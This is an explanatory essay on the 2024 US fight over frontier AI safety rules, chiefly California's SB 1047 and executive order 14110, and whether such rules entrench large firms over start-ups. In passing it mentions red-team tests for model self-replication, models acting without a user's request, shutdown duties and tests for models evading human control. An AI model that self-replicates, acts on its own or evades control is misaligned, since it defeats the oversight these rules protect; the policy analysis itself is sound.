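# Large AI firms, start-ups and safety rules: the 2024 US debate over who gets to build frontier AI

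## Frontier AI in 2024 and the rules that were proposed

In 2024 US lawmakers, regulators, investors and AI companies argued over whether safety rules for frontier AI models would leave the market for those models to a few large firms. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Much of the debate was about SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the most expensive models. Supporters said the duties were light and would apply only to developers with very large budgets. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that critics feared the bill would give control of AI to a few rich technology companies and hold back start-ups and open-source developers.

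### How a frontier model is made

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to an input. To train a model, a developer runs it on an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to improve its output. This takes a huge amount of simple arithmetic, much of it done in parallel, so developers use specialised AI chips.

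*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, describes who supplies AI chips and computing power. Nvidia and AMD design and sell AI chips, but outside companies such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. make them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also design chips, but developers can only rent those. The same three companies are the largest cloud providers, renting out computing power, and many AI developers train their models on rented machines.

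Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens of data (a token is a fragment of about three-quarters of a word). FTC staff estimated that this equals roughly 112 million novels. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on new data, often rankings by paid workers who compare several answers and mark the better ones.

The cost of training a frontier model depends on whether one counts the use of the hardware or its purchase. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the final training run cost $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying the GPT-4 hardware would have cost about $800 million. A newcomer that cannot rent hardware needs roughly the larger sum before training starts, so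 the difference matters to a debate about market entry. The cost of the most compute-intensive models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and on that trend the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that models then in training already cost close to $1 billion, which would put the industry ahead of the trend.

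Skilled staff are the other large expense. In the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, researchers and engineers accounted for 29 to 49 percent of total development cost, including their company shares, while energy made up 2 to 6 percent. The staff figures are rough because they depend on guesses about how much time each listed contributor spent on the model.

Once the model is ready, the developer can keep the weights private and sell access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the developer's servers. Or it can publish the weights, which makes the model an open-weight model. Anyone can then download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall copies that have been downloaded.

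Goldman named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta as the developers that some people expected regulation to favour. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google's DeepMind unit builds the Gemini models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Meta publishes the weights of Llama. OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly young companies. FTC staff counted, from public reports, $13.75 billion invested in OpenAI by Microsoft, and $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google invested in Anthropic. Kohler (2024) still called Anthropic a start-up in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, so the word could cover a firm with billions in backing as well as a firm of five people.

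### Developers, suppliers and the start-ups that build on models

People in the debate often spoke of "the AI market" when they meant several different markets. Concentration among model developers depends on how many firms can train a frontier model, and Cottier and colleagues expected rising costs alone to confine that training to a handful of large companies and government institutions. There is also concentration among suppliers, meaning how many firms sell the chips and computing power that every developer needs.

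Most start-ups, though, have no plan to train anything so large. They build products on models that other firms have trained, and so do bigger companies. For example, Snap made its "My AI" feature with OpenAI's API, and DoorDash runs a voice assistant on models it uses through Amazon's cloud. These companies care about access to good models at a price they can afford and on terms that will not change suddenly.

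Competition can be strong in one part of the AI industry and weak in another. Ten developers might compete fiercely at the frontier while all renting from the same three cloud providers. A safety rule might drive a couple of weaker developers out of frontier training without affecting a start-up that builds apps, provided that the remaining developers still undercut one another. A duty that applies only to training very large models does not fall on an app maker directly, but it could still affect one indirectly, for instance if developers responded by publishing fewer open-weight models. Anyone who claims that a rule "hurts competition" therefore needs to specify which market, and which firms in it.

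### Terms used in the dispute

Five terms recur on all sides.

- Licensing is a rule that forbids an activity until a government body gives permission. Under a licensing law for AI, a company might have to wait for a federal agency's approval before it trained a model above a certain size.
- A disclosure duty obliges a company to tell the government or the public something, and leaves it free to go ahead. A developer might send its safety test results to the Commerce Department and release the model the same afternoon.
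- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) above which a legal duty applies. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, a model that took 2 × 10^26 is covered and one that took 5 × 10^25 is not, whatever either model can do.
- Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation by the regulated firms to serve their own interests. Goldman recalled that many people suspected as much when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress in May 2023 to regulate AI.
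- Entrenchment is a lasting advantage for incumbents, the firms already established in a market, because entry or growth has become harder for rivals. If an audit costs $5 million whatever the size of the firm, a company with billions in revenue will hardly feel it, while a start-up may give up on training a large model.

Capture and entrenchment often appear together in the 2024 arguments, but either can occur without the other. A rule can entrench incumbents even if they opposed it, and incumbents can lobby for a rule that ends up not helping them.

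### Executive order 14110 and the events that followed

The first federal rule aimed at frontier models was a disclosure duty. President Biden signed executive order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023) carries its text. Section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, a national-defence statute, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. The companies had to report

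- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected them against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the weights, and how they guarded them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and what the company had done about the results.

Until the government issued testing guidance, the reports had to include any red-team results on a few named dangers, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities or replicate itself.

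The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds were interim, and the Secretary of Commerce was to define and update the technical conditions. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and total computing power. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would need about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. These reporting provisions did not require companies to wait for approval. The order also addressed competition. According to a later order in the Federal Register (2025), Order 14110 had made it a priority to keep AI open to small developers and entrepreneurs.

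SB 1047 adopted the 10^26 figure and attached much heavier duties to it. The timeline below places the bill's passage among the other events, using dates from *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) and Tech Policy Press's legislative tracker.

- January 2024: the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company to hand over information about their partnerships.
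- 7 February 2024: Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The state Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1.
- Early summer 2024: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an open letter against the bill. About a week later Wiener published a reply to a16z and to Y Combinator, a start-up incubator.
- 10 July 2024: FTC staff published a statement on open-weight models.
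- 15 August 2024: Wiener amended the bill substantially after advice from industry. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 to 9.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) to a focus on only the largest and most expensive models.
- January 2025: FTC staff published their report on the partnerships. On 20 January a new president rescinded executive order 14110, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

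### What SB 1047 required in June 2024

The bill changed several times, and much of the summer's dispute concerned the June version. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis that staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 18 June, contains the bill's text with the committee's proposed amendments.

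The duties applied to developers of "covered models", defined as models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and used computing power costing more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The March version, shown in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no dollar test and covered any model above 10^26 operations, as well as any model of similar performance. The Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the June threshold. From 2027, a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reset the compute threshold by regulation, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

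A company could also become the developer of a covered model by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune one. Below that amount, the modified copy counted as a derivative, and the original developer still had duties to guard against harm it might cause. The committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee against such harm. They noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on as few as 50 to 100 examples.

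The bill's central term was "critical harm". It covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting on its own, if the same conduct by a human would be a serious or violent felony, and other harms of comparable gravity. It excluded harm from information that was already publicly accessible.

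Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance", a standard explicitly short of certainty, that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to name the tests that would support this assurance and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the protocol every year and send a copy to the Frontier Model Division.

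It also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training, the model and every derivative under its control. Open-source developers had worried about copies that other people had downloaded, but the duty did not cover these. The committee rewrote the definition so that the shutdown switch could be built into the hardware rather than the model.

Before using or releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill prohibited commercial or public use if an unreasonable risk remained. From 1 January 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before release. This requirement comes close to licensing, although an auditor rather than the state would have issued the certificate, and the committee denied that the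 bill created a licensing regime.

Reporting duties continued after release. A senior officer had to certify compliance each year under penalty of perjury. The developer also had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of the weights or a model acting without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The Division could charge developers fees to cover its costs.

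The bill required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years and be able to cut the customer off. Those operators, and developers who sold access to covered models, had to publish uniform price schedules and avoid unlawful discrimination or anticompetitive conduct when setting prices or granting access. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that Wiener presented as a way for start-ups and researchers to take part in large-scale AI.

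The Attorney General could recover a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. A developer that had spent $200 million on everything except labor would thus have risked a penalty of up to $20 million for the first violation and $60 million after that. If staff make up 29 to 49 percent of development cost, as Cottier and colleagues estimate, excluding labor lowers the maximum first penalty from 10 percent of the total cost to about 5 to 7 percent.

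The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction, damages, a full shutdown or the deletion of the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Wiener described a narrower power to sue in his public reply to a16z and Y Combinator, which Goldman quoted. He said the state could act only if a developer had neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but according to the June analysis it could also act on an imminent threat.

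## The case that regulating model development protects large firms

The best-known competition argument against California's SB 1047 came from venture investors and start-up founders. They argued that safety duties on the people who train models would protect the largest companies, whatever legislators intended, because those companies could handle the duties and smaller rivals could not. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, a16z founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (2024) criticized government policy more broadly, calling bad policy the greatest threat to "Little Tech", their name for start-ups.

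Put together from the investors' and founders' texts, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed, so a small developer pays about as much as a large one.
2. Large firms spread that cost over far more revenue, and they already employ the lawyers.
3. When nobody can tell who will be liable for what, investors hold back, which hurts small firms first because they depend on outside money.
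4. Large firms have the means to shape the rules in their own favour.
5. Rules on model development will therefore leave fewer firms able to develop models.

Regulation could protect large firms even without regulatory capture, but only if smaller developers had to bear the duties, and supporters of SB 1047 denied that they would. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, pointed out that the bill's $100 million test was meant to target only the big players. He could make sense of the opposition only as a fear that once legislators took worries about AI catastrophe seriously, they would keep adding rules until they had killed the industry. He noted that the same objection could be made to any AI regulation. The investors argued more specifically that start-ups would soon cross the bill's thresholds.

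### Compliance as a fixed cost

Suppose a rule requires every developer of large models to write a safety protocol, run tests, pay an auditor and have lawyers check an annual certificate, at a total cost of $10 million a year. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that takes in $50 million. The smaller company has to raise more capital, train a smaller model or perhaps sell itself to the larger company. A founder who foresees this may never enter the market.

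a16z (2024) argued along these lines in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August and signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. Large software companies have "armies of lawyers" for such work, Ramaswamy wrote, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. The bill's sworn annual certificate would therefore increase concentration in the AI market. Lawyers would also tell their clients to list every conceivable risk, so that the state would get long documents of little use.

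The letter also said that there were no standard tests of AI safety, so auditors and developers would have to work out for themselves what counted as a sound audit. It added that the bill did not protect the confidential information in the reports, which competitors might obtain through a public records request.

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024), a trade body for investors in start-ups, also told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that compliance has "an outsized impact" on small teams whose entire focus is a new technology. In a firm of ten people, a founder who spends a month on a safety protocol loses a month of work on the product.

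This evidence is weak. Neither letter includes a dollar estimate of compliance costs. a16z said that even well-funded start-ups have little money left for lawyers, but the source it cited was a news article about why OpenAI might lose $5 billion in 2024, and OpenAI is not a typical small firm.

Comparing compliance costs with revenue can also mislead. SB 1047's duties began at $100 million of computing power, so for a company at that threshold, $10 million in compliance costs would be about a tenth of its computing spending. That is a real cost, but much less alarming than 20 percent of revenue. Not every cost would be fixed, since testing costs grow with the number of models and the bill's penalties rose with the cost of development. The argument is most convincing for a developer that is just large enough for the rule to apply and has little income yet.

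a16z thought start-ups that only build on other firms' models were indirectly at risk, because they could suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General had it shut down.

### Liability and investment

In a June 2024 open letter quoted by Goldman, a16z warned of a "chilling effect" on AI investment. The investors did not explain the mechanism, but it can be inferred from how venture funds work. A fund expects most of its companies to fail and a few to repay the money many times over. It can allow for a known cost, but a liability with no clear standard is harder to price, and the fund can avoid it by investing in something else. Google can pay for a training run out of its own revenue, whereas a start-up has to persuade new investors every year or two.

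Founders made a similar complaint in a letter that Y Combinator organised the same month. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* put the number of signatories at over 140 companies and described four objections:

- Developers should not be liable when other people misuse their models.
- Fixed numerical thresholds would soon become arbitrary, and developers might leave California to escape them.
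- The shutdown requirement could amount to a ban on open-source development.
- The bill's terms were so vague that judges could read them however they liked.

The complaint about vagueness had some merit. As a16z pointed out, the bill didn't define how far short of certainty "reasonable assurance" could fall. Courts might settle that over years of litigation, but developers would have to make decisions in the meantime. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes a related point about the duty to take "appropriate" precautions against misuse. Leading researchers disagree about which precautions work, so a developer can't be sure it has complied.

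The argument about the threat of prison was weaker. a16z conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but it still worried that officers would have to swear to judgements about the size and likelihood of harms, and might face prosecution for leaving one out.

Part of the NVCA letter criticized wording that the bill no longer contained. It quoted a duty to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a "hazardous capability", although the June text already used the terms reasonable assurance and critical harm. The older standard was much harder to meet, so the letter overstated the liability that investors would have faced under the bill as it stood in August.

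In his July reply to the investors, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) maintained that the bill left start-ups alone and that developers were already liable under tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful harm. a16z replied that contracts between developers and users usually bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. That is a fair point about customers who lose money because of faulty software. But it has little bearing on the mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure that SB 1047 dealt with, where many victims would have no contract with the developer and some would be dead or injured.

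The letters predicted a chilling effect on investment but named no investment that a fund had abandoned because of the bill. According to the NVCA's own figures, more than 850 Californian AI start-ups had raised $31 billion in 2024 by early August, and SB 1047 had been before the legislature for most of that time. These figures don't refute the prediction, because a bill that may fail deters less than a law in force, and investment might have been higher without the bill.

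### Whether large firms wanted the rules

Andreessen and Horowitz described a cycle in which start-ups grow dominant and then "pull the rope ladder up behind them". They argued that dominant firms seek regulatory capture, which they called a wall of laws that new start-ups cannot climb. They cited high prices and stagnating quality in education, health care and housing as signs of capture, but they did not analyze whether capture or something else was the cause, or show that the same thing was happening in AI.

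Some senators also suspected that AI safety rules would protect large firms. *Senate Hearing 118-732* is the official record of a Commerce Committee hearing on AI and privacy on 11 July 2024. At the hearing, J. D. Vance, then a senator from Ohio and later vice president, said that AI raised legitimate safety concerns, such as chatbots that help predators reach children. But he worried that people were using those concerns to justify rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have". The chief executives of large technology companies often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation, and Vance feared that a law passed under such pressure would benefit those companies at the expense of consumers.

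Morgan Reed, a witness for small software developers, agreed and called this the "normal behavior of any company that has significant compliance resources". Eric Schmitt, a senator from Missouri, said that only the largest companies could comply with sweeping regulations and that big technology firms supported such rules for that reason.

Reed's main example was a federal agency that would license large language models. Near the end of the hearing, according to Tech Policy Press's *Transcript*, Reed predicted that licensing would leave "three, four, maybe five competitors". These would be the firms with enough time and lawyers to get through the process, whether or not they had the best technology. SB 1047, however, did not require a state licence.

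Large developers' opposition to SB 1047 is evidence against the claim that the bill would have protected them from competition. Meta and Google both wrote to lawmakers against it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta warned that the bill would deter innovation, and Google warned that it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. a16z itself told Wiener that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns about it.

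Meta and Google opposed SB 1047, which suggests that they expected to lose more from its duties than they would gain from weaker competition. The argument that regulation protects large firms may still be partly right, since an executive can ask Congress for regulation in general and then fight a particular bill. But without that argument, the case against SB 1047 depends on costs and liability.

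### Regulating use instead of development

The critics proposed instead to punish people who use AI to do harm and leave developers free to train models. Schmitt gave the example of mail fraud, which is illegal whether the fraudster writes the letter with AI or with a pen. a16z reminded Wiener that federal law already forbids large cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction. The NVCA wanted rules for "specific high-risk applications". The Heritage Foundation's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), a commentary from a conservative think tank, also suggests looking at how people use a model.

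Under such a regime, a bank that used AI to decide on loans would have to comply with lending and civil rights law, but the company that trained the model would have no paperwork to file. The appeal for competition is that a new developer would pay no regulatory costs before it had a product. a16z also regarded this approach as the American tradition. It argued that US companies had succeeded partly because they were free to research and publish without much regulation until their products reached the public.

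A law against harmful use mostly takes effect after somebody has done harm. That is usually tolerable for fraud, because a court can compensate the victims and jail the offender, but it cannot compensate people killed in a biological attack. A person prepared to commit mass murder may not be deterred by another criminal charge, and a small developer that owed $500 million in damages would go bankrupt long before paying in full. If a model acted on its own, there might be no user to punish.

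a16z's answer was that the bill added little, because the worst acts were already crimes. This misses the purpose of the bill, which was to make developers take precautions so that other people would find those crimes harder to commit.

Rules on use can also apply in advance. Reed pointed to the Food and Drug Administration, which already handles approval of medical software that contains AI. Such checks work when an honest company wants to sell a product for a known purpose, but they don't stop a criminal who downloads a model or steals its weights and never seeks approval.

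a16z later moved some way towards its critics. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a nine-point plan that it published after the fight over SB 1047, still begins with punishing harmful uses. But it suggests that a federal technical office could test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control. It also accepts a short public disclosure for the more powerful base models, covering who built the model, when it came out and what it is for. Congress would take the lead on rules for model development, and the states would police harmful use within their borders. The plan even includes a public institute that could offer start-ups computing power, much like the CalCompute cluster in SB 1047.

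So the firm no longer proposed leaving model development entirely unregulated. It still did not propose requiring developers to hold back a model that did badly in the tests, which was the central requirement of SB 1047.

Rules on use also raise a competition problem, because they would affect start-ups that make apps more directly than SB 1047 did. App makers often can't inspect the training data or change the model, while the developer can. In written testimony, Reed called for incentives for whoever in the supply chain can reduce a risk, and for many risks that is the developer. At the same hearing, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told senators that big technology companies were arguing for attention only to a model's outputs. Kak thought this was "very clearly in service of their interests alone". On this account, large developers wanted much the same rule as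 the start-up investors did.

### The investors' interests and allies

Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, doubted that a16z was defending competition. In *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024), he argued that the firm promotes whatever helps its portfolio. In his view, it wants the government to leave AI alone because it holds AI start-ups. It objects to large companies when they compete with its start-ups but welcomes them when they buy one, because the sale pays the investors.

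The agenda itself supports the last charge. Andreessen and Horowitz complained that regulators were blocking large companies from acquiring start-ups. Such a sale rewards founders and their backers, and it may encourage others to start companies, but it can also remove a future rival. Y Combinator's president, Garry Tan (2024), took a different position on competition policy in *Why YC went to DC*, asking for forceful remedies against the largest firms. He wanted the government to make them open their products to rivals' software and stop them from favouring their own services.

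The investors' financial interest does not make the fixed-cost argument false. House Science Committee Democrats, who had no stake in a16z's portfolio, also worried about small firms. In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly about SB 1047, they argued that openness gives small firms access to markets. The investors' interest matters most when readers have no other evidence for a claim, as was the case in 2024 for the cost of compliance.

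On 1 November 2024, about a month after Newsom's veto, a16z's founders published *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella. They asked for regulation that focuses on the "application and misuse" of technology. They wanted new rules only where the benefits outweighed the costs, including bureaucracy for start-ups, and they asked governments to protect open-source models. They admitted that the two companies "might not agree on everything".

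Four months earlier, Andreessen and Horowitz had accused incumbents of trying to "strangle startup competition in the cradle". Microsoft's signature on the statement fits poorly with that accusation, since one of the largest incumbents was now asking for light rules. It doesn't change the argument about cost, because an audit burdens a small developer more than a large one regardless of Microsoft's position. But the statement does show that a policy can suit both start-ups and a dominant supplier. Microsoft stood to earn money from start-ups that built on its cloud, and the statement contained no antitrust measures of the kind Tan had wanted.

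Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a $100 million network whose launch Fortune (2025) reported in August 2025. The network is built around a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife together gave another $25 million. *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections*, by Americans for Financial Reform, notes that OpenAI is also in a16z's portfolio. The investors who spoke for Little Tech therefore owned part of a company that critics had expected safety rules to favour.

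A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and has backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic's support for more regulation fits the argument that leading labs seek rules that protect them, but Brockman is a counterexample. Because leading labs or their executives have funded both sides, the donations are poor evidence that incumbents as a group want safety rules, and no evidence of how such rules would affect a small developer.

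The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety, who ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The group's largest bet on a competitive general election race also failed in November, when Darline Graham lost a Senate election in South Carolina. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money crypto and AI super PACs put into competitive races went to losing candidates.

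By then the link with OpenAI had weakened. Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the Brockmans never gave the second $25 million that Leading the Future had announced from them for 2026. In June Brockman told OpenAI staff that the super PAC had become a distraction and that the couple had no plans to give more. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said that no outside political group represented its views.

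## The case for safety duties limited to the costliest models

Senator Wiener agreed that a safety law could catch start-ups by accident. In his July 2024 letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, he said he had added the $100 million test to prevent this.

Supporters' case for safety duties depended on limiting them to the costliest models. They expected that the first models able to help someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid would be the most capable ones. Only a few rich companies could afford to train those, so a law could address the most serious dangers by regulating only those companies. The companies had already promised to test their models for such dangers. A law would require them to keep that promise even when competition made it inconvenient, and start-ups would have no new duties.

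In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) set out the evidence of danger for Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, who opposed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their own models. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that serious misuse might be as little as one to three years away. These were forecasts, and the bill's sponsors acknowledged in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that existing models did not have such capabilities.

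Wiener defended the compute threshold by pointing out that testers had already checked the released models for highly hazardous capabilities, and that all of those models had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He argued that the law could therefore safely exempt models of that size. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a smaller model trained on the right data could also be dangerous.

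Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's models, were the bill's best-known scientific supporters. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Bengio (2024) also defended it against criticism from Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and described its compliance requirements as light.

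### Why promises might not be enough

The largest developers had made safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The bill's sponsors said many of these developers already ran tests like those in the bill, which raised the question of what a law would add.

Wiener replied that nobody knew "who will run these companies in a year or five years" or what profit pressures they would face, The Markup reported. Suppose two labs are about to release competing models, and one finds its model gives useful help with pathogens. Fixing the problem will take three months, during which the other lab can win its customers. Both labs have a reason to cut testing short if it is voluntary, but the careful lab loses less by waiting if the state can penalise either of them for cutting it short.

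Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, alleged that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that internal rules required. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. The episode came before the White House commitments, so it is evidence that internal procedures can fail but not that companies had broken their public promises.

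Amodei gave more direct evidence in Anthropic's letter to Newsom. He wrote that some developers still had no safety and security protocol, that others had been vague about theirs, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading people about its protocol or test results. He saw "very little downside" in requiring every large developer to adopt some protocol and be honest about it.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 1047, was harsher. In the CalMatters opinion piece *California shouldn't buy Big Tech talking point*, he accused Google and Meta of making grand promises about safety and then lobbying against a bill that would write them into law. The accusation is only partly fair, because the bill did more than turn existing promises into law. A company that makes a voluntary promise decides for itself what counts as an adequate test, while SB 1047 would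 have given the Attorney General and the courts a say. It would also have added outside audits and penalties.

### How start-ups could benefit

Wiener ended his July letter by arguing that start-ups stood to gain from safety rules. A catastrophe would damage public trust in AI, and a collapse in trust could "constrain or perhaps even negate the industry's license to experiment".

He did not spell out how this would affect small firms, but an example shows how it could. Suppose a large lab's model helps criminals shut down a regional power grid. Congress responds with a licensing law for all AI companies, and hospitals and banks cancel their AI contracts. A five-person company that uses the model to schedule appointments loses its customers, although it did nothing wrong and could not have prevented the attack. Only the lab can retrain the model, so a duty on the lab protects the smaller company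 at no direct cost to that company.

Wiener gave no estimate of this benefit and no example from another industry. It depended on how likely a catastrophe was and how much the bill would have reduced that risk, neither of which anyone could measure in 2024. Start-ups could also have lost out if the duties had made models more expensive or led developers to withhold them.

### Wiener's letter and the reply from a16z

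Wiener's letter answered four complaints about perjury, liability, relocation and open source. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied to each of them on 2 August.

Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". Wiener called this a scare tactic, because an honest mistake or a wrong prediction about a model is not perjury. a16z largely accepted Wiener's point but said California's standard is wilfulness, which means being willing to commit the act and knowing the relevant facts. An officer who honestly misjudged a risk should be safe under either description.

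a16z had a better point about novelty. As far as it knew, software developers had never before had to swear to a government about the risks of products that were not yet on sale. That could make a cautious executive delay a release even if no prosecutor would ever bring a case. Anthropic also wanted the references to perjury removed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*.

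On liability, Wiener said that any injured party could sue under tort law, whereas only the Attorney General could sue under SB 1047. a16z replied that the bill's duties and penalties went well beyond tort law. Both descriptions are accurate, because the bill limited who could sue but created more duties that a developer could breach.

Wiener's reassurance about liability is also hard to reconcile with other arguments for the bill. Amodei counted clearer liability among its main benefits, reasoning that a company would write a better safety protocol if the protocol's quality affected what the company owed after a disaster. Gandhi told The Markup that liability was "alien to tech" and that this was what worried the companies. If SB 1047 had barely changed developers' liability, it would have given them little new reason to be careful.

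The two sides also disagreed about whether companies could escape the bill by leaving California. Wiener said it applied to any developer doing business in the state, so a lab that moved to Texas would still be covered. He told the investors that people had also predicted an exodus over California's 2018 privacy law, and it never happened. a16z replied that the bill's text did not mention doing business in California and that courts presume a state's law applies only within its borders. This was a serious legal objection, and Wiener cited no clause in his letter that would answer it.

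The firm's economic evidence was weaker. It noted that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023 and that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs, but it did not show that regulation was the cause. Its more relevant example was that Apple and Meta had announced they would withhold some AI models from the European Union because of its rules. A developer might likewise stay in California but withhold a model from customers there, including start-ups that wanted to build on it.

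The last dispute was over the shutdown duty and open-source models. Wiener said he had amended the bill to make it "crystal clear" that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession. a16z disagreed, arguing that the words about the developer's control applied only to modified versions, so the duty still covered the original model wherever it was. The bill also set up an advisory committee on open source, which Wiener presented as a benefit. a16z expected the committee's guidelines only to add burdens for open models, which already had to meet every other requirement.

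Neither letter dealt fully with Lofgren's objection. In her own letter to Wiener, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she wrote that small companies had advanced models only because larger ones released them, and that the larger companies would stop if they were liable for other people's misuse. The sponsors answered that a developer could publish any model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. That would protect most releases if the tests were reliable, but a developer would still have to judge what other people might do with a model after modifying it.

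### Where the large companies stood

Business groups opposed the bill early. A coalition led by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, wrote to senators on 26 March that AI safety was a matter for the federal government. In August, a coalition letter published by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, still opposed the bill, arguing that its impact went "far beyond 'Big Tech'".

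Rob Sherman, a privacy executive at Meta, wrote in June that the safety tests the bill required did not yet exist and that its obligations on open-source providers were unrealistic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also warned that the bill would discourage "a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". Meta, one of the largest incumbents, was therefore using the Little Tech argument. It had a commercial reason to do so because it published its own model weights, but the argument could still be right.

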